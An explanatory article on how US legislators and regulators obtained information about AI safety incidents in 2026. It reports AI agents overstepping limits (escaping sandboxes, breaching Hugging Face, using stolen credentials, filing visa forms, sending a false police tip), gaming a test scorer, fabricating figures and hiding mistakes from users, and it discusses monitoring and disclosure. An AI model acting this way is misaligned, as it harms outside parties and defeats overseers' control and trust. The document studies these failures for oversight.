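# Compelled disclosure of AI safety incidents: how legislators and regulators get information from developers

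## What counts as an AI safety incident and how governments learn of one

Compelled disclosure of AI safety incidents is the use of law to make a company tell legislators, regulators or the public about incidents in which its AI system caused harm or escaped its controls. It mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These companies hold nearly all the evidence, including the logs of each step a model took, the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the records of the tests during which many incidents happen. Outsiders therefore depend on what the companies disclose, whether voluntarily or under compulsion.

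Even an organisation directly affected by an incident may not notice it. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website during a test. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). They then found it in their records, marked as spam, with the name and contact fields blank.

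In most such cases, the AI vendor has more of the evidence than the affected organisation. When a vendor hosts an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools), it has the agent's trajectory, the full sequence of its actions, according to the co-founder of the security company Mitiga in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The organisation whose systems the agent used has only its own access logs, which can show that a form arrived or a file left but little about why. Running the model again is a poor substitute for the original record, because AI systems may respond differently under similar conditions. Participants in a workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) raised that difficulty, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

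### Defining the incident

An AI safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or escapes or defeats its operator's controls, even if no one outside is affected. US officials were still working out how to categorize these incidents in 2026. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at the NIST workshop in May, proposed two categories. In the first, AI is the object, as when someone steals a model, poisons its training data or otherwise attacks its security. In the second, AI is the subject, and its development, use or malfunction causes harm. The paper's examples of the second range from a criminal who uses a model to help create a bioweapon to a model that hallucinates or games its measure of success.

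As worded, that second category required harm, so it would not have covered an agent that broke out of a test environment but damaged nothing.

Guidance of 16 October 2026 filled the gap. NIST issued it together with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), as a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents. CISA described the main concern as unreleased, cutting-edge agents with reduced safeguards and other high-risk systems closed to the public, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A law firm's account in the National Law Review gives the two definitions that matter most for disclosure:

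- A control incident occurs when one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions, and those actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures by which the operator limits the task or ensures human oversight. The policies may be explicit or implicit.
- A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The official term is "SI control incident". "SI" stands for "super intelligence" but does not indicate how capable the system is. An executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" for the same technologies, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

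The first definition is broad for two reasons. The operator's policies may be implicit, so an agent can breach them without breaking any written rule. The definition also applies whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected, as Joseph Hoefer stresses in a commentary on the guidance, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The Mitiga co-founder estimates that four frontier developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, and that about half reached an outside party. The tally is informal and comes from someone in the security business, but if it is roughly right, a definition that required an outside victim would exclude about half of the known cases.

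The word "uninstructed" further narrows the definition to actions that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent reads and obeys them, a technique called prompt injection, the three agencies treat the resulting action as instructed. They treat the behaviour of a model with a deliberately hidden backdoor the same way. Neither prompt injection nor a backdoor is the primary cause of a control incident.

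Drawing the line there is useful in practice because the two cases call for different responses. If an attacker steered the agent, the operator has to deal with the attacker and the opening they used, but if the agent departed from its task unprompted, the operator has to look at the model's training and the limits placed around it. The Mitiga co-founder considers the guidance's exclusion of prompt injection and backdoored models a blind spot, and an important one for security chiefs whose organisations could become victims. However, Raunak and Cihon listed prompt injection among cybersecurity incidents, and a prompt injection attack that leads an AI system to cause harm is still an AI safety incident in the broad sense.

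A harder problem for disclosure is that somebody has to decide which kind of event took place using the agent's transcript, which the developer holds. The developer will usually be the first to classify its own incident, and often nobody else will be able to check the classification.

### Source and target

NIST's glossary defines a *security incident* as any occurrence that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or the information in it, or that violates security or acceptable-use policies. Incident responders who use this definition normally start with a system that has been attacked and try to find out who attacked it. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble rather than the target.

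A control incident can also be a computer security incident, as when an agent leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's servers. Other control incidents have little to do with computer security. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical machinery in unauthorised ways, contacts outside parties or carries out a financial transaction without authority. An agent may also have permission to use a tool but use it for something outside its task. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not to place an order, and that may still place one through a valid account.

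A case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 shows how the definitions work. The company had given an unreleased research model a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reported that the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. The model then found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reported that a department spokesman put the total at 20 visa applications, none of which the department processed because all were incomplete.

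The task was supposed to stay inside a practice environment, but the model used the live site without being told to. Hoefer concludes that this looks a lot like a control incident, which seems right, although one could argue over whether the actions were "significant". Anthropic described the real-world impact of this group of cases as minimal. The episode barely counts as a cybersecurity incident, because nobody had hacked the model, the form was open to the public, and the department said its systems were never compromised.

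Small changes to the facts would move the case to another category. If the model had opened the live form and a network block had stopped it from pressing the button, the event would probably have been a near-miss. If the model had filed the visa applications because of hidden instructions on a hostile web page, it would have been following an adversary's instructions, and the event would have fallen outside the definition of a control incident, even though the State Department would have received the same 20 forms.

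### Three moments

The reporting lag is the time between an incident and the developer's first telling someone else about it. It consists of the time the developer takes to detect the incident and the time it then takes to report it. The lag may be different for the affected party, the government and the public, since the developer may tell them at different times.

Delays in detecting an incident and delays in reporting it have different causes and remedies. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and nine more to notify the police, according to dates in the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026). The police complained of a single "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident". A legal deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would have applied only to the nine days.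 To detect incidents sooner, companies have to monitor their agents more closely, and participants in NIST's workshop warned that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and user identities may miss unauthorised agent actions entirely.

A deadline that runs from discovery also gives a company a reason not to look very hard for incidents. A company that reviews its logs twice a year can truthfully say it reports everything within days of finding it. Outsiders will struggle to check this, because the date of detection normally comes from the company. The Philadelphia police could find the date of the tip in their own records, but they got the date of its discovery from Anthropic.

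### The routes to a government

People in the field distinguish reporting from the looser exchange of lessons among developers, researchers and officials. Slides from the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe information sharing as continuous and multi-directional, and incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. Legislators and regulators have six main ways to get the facts of an incident from a developer, here in rough order of legal force:

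1. Voluntary disclosure is publication or notification that no law requires, so the developer decides what to include and when. Anthropic disclosed three cases in July 2026 in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, as it recalled in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
2. A request letter comes from legislators who want answers or documents. The company may suffer bad publicity if it ignores the letter, but it faces no legal penalty.
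3. Model access lets a government body test a model or inspect its records, usually with the developer's agreement. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, discovered through its own testing that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, and reported it in August 2026.
4. A regulator's demand obliges a company to supply documents, answers or testimony, often before any lawsuit exists. In the United States it commonly takes the form of a civil investigative demand, which the agency can ask a court to enforce.
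5. A subpoena is a formal order to testify or hand over documents. A witness who defies one from a congressional committee risks proceedings for contempt of Congress.
6. A standing reporting duty is a law that obliges developers to report defined incidents by a deadline, before anyone asks.

A disclosure route with more legal force does not necessarily produce more information. Letters, regulators' demands and subpoenas are generally sent because someone outside the company already suspects an incident. If Anthropic had not disclosed what happened with the visa forms, the State Department would have had 20 incomplete applications and probably no reason to ask an AI company about them. Only voluntary disclosure, model access and a reporting duty are well suited to revealing an incident that nobody outside the company has heard of, and each has a weakness. A developer can stay silent where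 disclosure is voluntary, and a reporting duty covers only incidents that fit its definition and that the developer has detected.

Officials with access to a model can observe its behaviour directly, but testing a finished model reveals little about what happened in earlier training runs. Access also tends to depend on the developer's consent. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the company worked with the US government to test its Fable 5 model before release. In a private arrangement from September 2026, Anthropic agreed to let the outside evaluator METR examine its cybersecurity incidents for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary, but under the agreement both sides had to approve any extension.

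Governments get some information from employees who speak up and from researchers who find traces of an agent's activity elsewhere, rather than from the company itself. Reuters journalists Merken and Scarcella (2026) report in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, outside researchers identified further incidents that they linked to OpenAI's agents.

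### The starting point in US law

According to Merken and Scarcella, the United States had no single federal law aimed at developers of highly capable AI as of 16 September 2026. It also had no broad legal requirement that they publicly disclose dangerous model behaviour, alarming new capabilities or deceptive conduct that had not already caused concrete harm, and no incident-reporting system that generally required them to disclose dangerous behaviour when they discovered it.

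Some incidents triggered duties under laws written for companies in general, such as those on data breaches and events that matter to investors. But a developer that found alarming behaviour in a test might still have no clear obligation to make it public if there was no data breach, effect on investors, harm to consumers or industry-specific rule.

The general laws mostly apply when an incident has certain consequences, such as exposed personal data or a material loss, while the October definition of a control incident depends on whether an agent got around its operator's limits. A developer could therefore have no general federal duty to report an agent that defeated every control around it but was shut down before it did any damage, even though this would clearly be a control incident.

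The visa forms seem to fall into a similar gap, because the department processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems. Anthropic still notified the agencies involved and briefed the White House. The administration responded by announcing that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, but the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA a week later was voluntary.

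## What developers disclosed on their own in 2026, and when

Without a general federal duty to report, US officials depended in 2026 on what developers chose to tell them and on what outsiders happened to notice. CNA reported in November that OpenAI and other AI companies had often disclosed breakouts by their agents weeks or months after the event, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. The main cases, in the order in which they began, were these:

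| Incident | When it happened | Developer detected it | Affected party or government learned of it | Public learned of it | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six cases of unexpected behaviour by OpenAI models | from October 2025 | 25 May to 9 August (where dated) | — | 16 September | OpenAI |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | from April | — | — | 30 July | Anthropic |
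| Google incident involving three companies | May | — | — | September | A press report, which Google then confirmed |
| Anthropic model files 20 visa applications on a live government site | one in May, 19 in August | — | by October | October | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents and the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | 18 June | — | 10 September | — | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face noticed by 16 July and learned of OpenAI's role on 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face |
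| Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false tip | July | late September | early October | October | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents fill a dormant German wiki with posts | — | reportedly weeks before September | — | 4 September | Outside researchers |

Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

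Outsiders forced the disclosure in the wiki case. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a site for software developers that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade, and published their findings on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

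### Slow detection and slow reporting

The shortest delay was in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI told the victim nine days after the attack started. The Australian government heard about the Medicare portal after 84 days. Google's case took roughly four months to become public. The first of Anthropic's three breaches took between three and four months, and the earliest visa form took between four and five months. One of OpenAI's six cases took about eleven months.

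No detection date is available for most of these incidents, including the Medicare case, so it is unclear how much of the delay was due to slow reporting.

Most of the delay in the Hugging Face and Philadelphia cases was the time the developers took to detect the incidents. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and told the public the next day. In the Philadelphia case, 72 of the 81 days had passed before Anthropic found the false tip.

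In the eleven-month case, an unreleased OpenAI model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. The Indian Express dates the upload to October 2025, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives 25 May 2026 as the date when OpenAI discovered what appears to be the same case. If it is, OpenAI took about seven months to notice the upload and another 114 days to disclose it.

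The problem in the wiki incident seems to have been reporting. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks and said nothing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. If that is right, a reporting deadline that started at discovery could have led to earlier disclosure, while better monitoring would have made no difference.

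### Warning signs before the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The response to the attack on the company took only nine days, but OpenAI staff had seen related behaviour much earlier. The technical report OpenAI published on 26 August includes a detailed chronology of what they saw.

OpenAI had been training and testing models in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them away from the internet and from one another. Around 26 May, an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. The agents had improvised the board inside the software repository from which they were supposed to download packages.

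On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a set of tasks that tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and saw that agents were using the repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

Heavy agent activity then made the repository unavailable late on 4 July. The next day responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it, and OpenAI took it offline. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had reached the public internet again, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face's systems.

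Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely conceded this, writing that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also wrote that in early July the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

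The date of discovery is hard to determine. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, one day after the alert that led it to the attack, 15 days after it found the compromised repository, 23 days after on-call staff let the test continue, and 55 days after a team first saw the message board. Most of those dates come before the attack, so they could not have started a deadline for reporting it, but they could have started one for reporting a control incident or a near-miss. A law with such a deadline would have to specify whose knowledge counts as the company's.

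On 6 July, a day after finding the compromise, OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of the repository software, about the flaw that its agents had exploited. Security teams have an established practice for reporting a flaw to the software's maker, but they had no comparable practice for telling anyone that a group of AI agents had found the flaw and used it.

### How OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents

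Hugging Face published a security disclosure on 16 July. It had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

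On 19 July, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity from agents that had begun to attack OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the alert led OpenAI to investigate. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform, and they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigators had found the address of OpenAI's repository.

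Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, reports instead that OpenAI was unaware until Hugging Face informed it several weeks later. This cannot be right, because the attack ended on 13 July and OpenAI announced its role eight days later, on 21 July.

Even if Hugging Face had stayed silent, OpenAI might well have contacted it, because OpenAI's responders had the stolen credentials. But they had them only because the agents went on to attack OpenAI. OpenAI says that nothing the agents did inside Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July triggered its response. It estimates that the monitoring it has since deployed, which examines the models' written reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

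### What OpenAI published and left out

The 37-page August report includes a table that times key events to the minute. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. It described the damage to its own infrastructure, including damage from attacks that had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. It also disclosed that on 26 May, in unrelated work, agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository there. The public learned of this 92 days later.

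OpenAI said it had investigated extensively and published in detail. In a post accompanying the report, it wrote that it had worked closely with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding, and that it was publishing its full technical report. The report's level of detail supports much of that claim.

One affected company appears in the report only as "Organization 1". The agents used a customer's account on its platform from 9 to 13 July to store credentials and attack tools. OpenAI says it found no evidence of harm to Organization 1 beyond the use of that account. Outsiders cannot easily test this, because they do not know which company to ask. They can more easily check OpenAI's account of what happened at Hugging Face, which published its own technical timeline. The evaluator METR compared that timeline with the agents' records and found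 that the two agreed on when the agents lost access.

The report also contains little about the decisions made inside OpenAI before the attack. OpenAI wrote that it was focusing on technical lessons and was still reviewing separately how it responds to alignment incidents (cases in which a model acts against its developer's intentions). The decision on 27 June to let the test run is probably among the most important facts for a legislator, and OpenAI had not finished examining how it handles such decisions.

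### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

OpenAI also let outsiders look at the evidence. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit research organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's report. Their joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes its terms and limits with unusual openness.

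The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The original plan was for two, from 29 to 31 July, but OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and on 15 and 16 August. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The investigators got better evidence through their return visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, step-by-step records of what individual agents did and reasoned, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out in a draft that this material was incomplete, OpenAI used a simple search for agents that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. METR then tried to trace 100 random messages from the board to the agents that wrote them, and from this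 estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the attack.

With this material, METR established that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI reported that the agents expected Hugging Face to hold material relevant to their test tasks, including solutions. METR concluded that their main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it, rather than to steal answers. Many of the agents had unintentionally been given tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed.

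OpenAI set the boundaries of the inquiry. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the investigators could look only at events from 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal period as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly everything it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, one of which OpenAI had asked for: whether the design of the test had contributed to it. They agreed to leave out:

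- the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards
- the extent of the security compromise
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies
- whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern of similar incidents.

The first sighting of the message board, in May, therefore fell outside the period. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July fell inside it, but none of the seven questions asked how well OpenAI had handled them. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or try to confirm its claims. The only public explanation of why the early warnings had no effect comes from OpenAI.

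### Redactions and remaining doubts

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's text, except for the general scope and terms of the engagement. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the published version, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the main model in the attack.

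METR negotiated a partial safeguard against misleading cuts. It placed a statement at the top of the report that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers cannot see the missing material, so they have to rely on METR's word.

The strength of that assurance depends on METR's independence. METR wrote that its work relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that it knew its report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. These considerations affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

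Some uncertainty came from the evidence. The investigators could not query the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, and they could not search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to change or delete messages. METR thought it unlikely that they had done so but could not rule it out. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, all of them small and obvious experiments. METR found no case of an agent successfully rewriting its log afterwards, but could not rule that out either.

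The transcripts were also too long for three people to read. The investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. METR said it could not rule out that the model had lied in some of its analysis.

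Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress from Texas, objected that giving hand-picked investigators "six days of supervised access is not public release", Mother Jones reported. He is right that the logs stayed with the company, but the six days are a poor measure of how much the investigators saw. METR described OpenAI as very forthcoming and thought the exercise set an excellent precedent. What METR saw depended on OpenAI's goodwill, and OpenAI was fairly generous in this case, so both assessments can be true.

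### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

The wiki episode led OpenAI to write rules for future disclosures. The company confirmed its role on 5 September and said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting such behaviour. It published them on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The company had often waited to collect several cases into one report, or had put them in the documents that accompany a new model. It now intends to publish cases even before it has fully fixed the behaviour.

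The framework covers misalignment, which OpenAI defines broadly as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. This includes cases that involve neither a security breach nor serious harm. The Next Web pointed out that the European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI had signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly count as either.

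Any OpenAI employee can flag a case. Investigators then assess what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether public disclosure is appropriate. They assign the case to one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes:

- Ready for disclosure: the case needs little further investigation, and OpenAI aims to publish it within six business days.
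- Minor investigation: the case needs more technical review, and OpenAI aims to publish it within 12 business days.
- Larger investigation, or "slow track": the case is complex and may require a broader safety review or notice to a third party. It has no fixed timetable.

OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the track for large investigations, Varghese reports in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*. The company's own rules would therefore have set no publication deadline for the most serious incident of the year. One reasonable argument for this is that a complicated break-in takes longer to reconstruct than a fabricated citation. But a company could publish a short notice quickly and the full analysis later, which is roughly what OpenAI did in July and August.

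Senior safety and alignment leaders at OpenAI decide whether a flagged case needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express, and technical staff decide whether to publish it, according to ITPro. The framework has no numerical threshold, such as a minimum loss or number of people affected, and does not commit OpenAI to publishing every unusual output. OpenAI said it planned to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. It was also working on proposals for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government.

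Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, described the framework as a process for reporting safety issues internally, which is an important part of it. In June and July, news of the message board did not reach the people who could have acted on it, and a channel open to every employee might have helped. The channel could also bring more cases to the public, but only if the staff in charge approve them.

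### The six cases released with the framework

OpenAI published six reports on the same day, and they give an idea of what it considers worth disclosing. Two concern the summaries a model writes for itself to continue a long task. An unreleased research model inserted unrelated instructions into its summaries, including some to disregard its normal constraints, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, several instances wrote notes to themselves to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour from the user.

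Two other incidents involved sources. In the first, a model asked for earnings figures for a California county searched for exposed API keys (codes that give a program access to an online service) and used them without permission. It still could not find the figures, so it invented them and presented them as real. In the second, a model had correctly answered a question about the size of lakes but needed a source to cite, so it uploaded its own file to the internet without telling the user. This seems to be the upload from October 2025.

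The last two resemble the Hugging Face case on a smaller scale. In one, models used a software repository as a message board. In the other, from April 2026, agents were supposed to complete a workbook together using only local files. When they had trouble sharing the files, one agent put them on a public hosting site and sent the others a link.

Financial Express gives discovery dates for most of these cases. OpenAI discovered the self-written instructions on 9 August, 38 days before publication, and the hidden mistakes on 9 July, 69 days before. It had known about at least three of the others since 25 May, 114 days before. Even the quickest disclosure took 27 business days, more than twice the new target for a minor investigation. The framework would therefore have sped up disclosure in all the dated cases, unless OpenAI had put them on the slow track.

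OpenAI cautioned that the reports describe individual cases and do not show how often such behaviour occurs. This makes them less useful to a regulator, who would want to know whether a problem is becoming more common. The 27 summaries could be a large or a tiny share of the cases OpenAI examined. A rise in the number of published reports could mean that models had become worse, that monitoring had improved or that staff had approved more cases for release.

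### What remained the company's choice

Voluntary disclosure produced more detail about the Hugging Face attack than any law then required. Senator Josh Hawley used this information when he opened an inquiry in September, citing the findings of METR and Redwood Research in his letter to OpenAI. Without their access to the transcripts, he would have had little independent evidence that the agents had been "exhibiting rogue behavior" while the tests continued.

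That evidence reached him because OpenAI chose to release it, and OpenAI also decided the timing and the redactions. House members wanted other material from the same records and asked OpenAI to provide internal incident logs from the breach by 24 August. OpenAI provided some of them on 31 August, a week late and five days after publishing what it called its full technical report.

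## Letters from members of Congress

The House members who asked OpenAI for its incident logs did so by letter. Any member of Congress can send such a letter without a vote, a hearing or a judge's approval.

Members sent OpenAI at least six letters of this kind about its agents between July and October 2026:

| Sender | Position | Date | Request | Deadline | What OpenAI sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
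| Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez | Chair and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee | 31 July | A briefing | — | Unclear |
| Greg Casar and 28 other House members | Members acting without a committee | 10 August | Public release of logs, 23 questions | 24 August | A reply on 31 August, without logs |
| Greg Casar | Member acting without a committee | 2 September | The unanswered questions | 15 September | Unclear |
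| Richard Blumenthal | Senator acting without a committee | 9 September | Seven questions | 24 September | Unclear |
| Josh Hawley | Chair of a Senate subcommittee | 9 September | 16 questions, many documents | 1 October | Unclear |
| Greg Casar and other House Democrats | Members acting without a committee | 29 October | 11 sets of questions | 13 November | — |

### Why the sender's position matters

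A letter from the chair of a committee or subcommittee carries more weight than one from an ordinary member. Chairs can usually call hearings, and many can issue a subpoena or ask their committee for one. A company that refuses a chair's written request may therefore face the same questions again in a subpoena that a court can enforce.

The law on false statements makes it a crime to knowingly give Congress materially false information in an investigation that a committee or subcommittee has authorised. A company can leave a chair's questions unanswered, but it risks prosecution if it lies in its answers. The law probably doesn't cover answers to a letter from a member acting alone.

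Chairs can also offer a company confidentiality. In September 2025 Hawley asked several technology companies for documents about chatbots and children, and invited them to discuss with his staff a confidentiality agreement for proprietary material, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). In his letter of August 2026, Casar asked OpenAI to publish its logs. That request is much harder to grant because the logs contain the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI had treated as intellectual property when it redacted METR's report, and may describe attack methods others could copy.

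In some letters, members of Congress request testimony rather than documents. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, declined an invitation to testify in Sen. Hawley's chatbot inquiry, as the senator's office noted in *ICYMI*. In November 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify about an espionage campaign in which attackers had an AI model do most of the work. Amodei was also free to decline, and Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who led its team for testing dangerous capabilities, to the December hearing.

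Companies have several reasons to answer anyway. Ignoring a letter looks bad and gives a committee chair a reason to escalate. A written reply lets the company choose which facts to emphasise. Developers also want a say in future laws. On the day Hawley and Blumenthal wrote, OpenAI was urging Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements, including incident-reporting rules, according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

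### The House letter of 10 August

Ogles and Ramirez were the first members of Congress to write to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, ten days after the company admitted its role in it (Ogles, 2026). They requested a briefing on how the models had got around their safeguards and why OpenAI had not noticed sooner, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). The Next Web noted in August that theirs was still the only formal request backed by a committee. A briefing can provide information quickly, but a private one leaves the public no record to check.

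Casar's letter took the opposite approach and asked for nearly everything in public. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published it in full. Its 23 numbered questions, many with several parts, fall into six groups:

- **Sequence of events:** when the agents started to bypass OpenAI's controls, when OpenAI found out, and at what point it could have stopped them.
- **Models:** which models took part, whether they had the same safety training as public ones, and how OpenAI had classified them under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets safeguards for dangerous capabilities.
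- **Monitoring and warnings:** whether OpenAI was watching the test, whether any model had disabled monitoring, and whether anyone had warned the company of the risk.
- **Agents' motives:** the task prompt, the scoring incentives and the agents' reasoning.
- **Other incidents:** how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised boundary, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to a government, an affected company or the public.
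- **Future conduct:** what OpenAI would change, and whether it would keep pursuing AI that improves itself before it had guardrails in place.

The fifth group matters most for oversight because only OpenAI could say how many other boundary violations it had recorded. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on its systems, so OpenAI would have faced questions about that attack anyway.

### OpenAI's reply

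OpenAI answered the letter on 31 August, a week after the deadline.

Accounts differ on whether the reply included any logs. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI had provided some. However, Casar (2026), who had received the reply and whose office linked to it publicly, told OpenAI on 2 September, "You have failed to release the logs like the letter asked." The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) also reported that OpenAI had not provided the logs, so Casar's version is very likely correct.

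According to Casar, the reply directed members to a conference talk, a blog post, the METR and Redwood Research report, and technical reports from Hugging Face and JFrog. All of this was already public. The press reported one statement in the reply as news, that OpenAI's engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities" (Reuters, *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*, 2026). But The Next Web noted that OpenAI had already described that work publicly.

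Casar listed nine matters that OpenAI had left unanswered. The basic chronology of the attack is not among them, presumably because the technical report had covered it. The main gaps were these:

- The number of times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission. A footnote in the reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe or count them.
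- Reported cases in which someone or something had disconnected monitoring during earlier tests. OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied them.
- The models' classification under the Preparedness Framework, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test.
- The number of boundary violations in the past year, and how many OpenAI had disclosed.
- Whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any government agency about the attack. The reply named none.
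- What had happened to the credentials and data that the agents took.

OpenAI explained one well-known incident in detail, but it did not say how often similar incidents happened or whether it had followed its own safety policy.

Anthropic received a similar letter and gave a similar response. It released no logs and did not fully answer most of the questions, according to the Office of Rep. Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). It also did not say how many times its internal models had exceeded their authorised limits in the past year. A full answer should have counted a May incident in which one of its models filed a visa application on a live government site, if Anthropic had found the incident before it replied.

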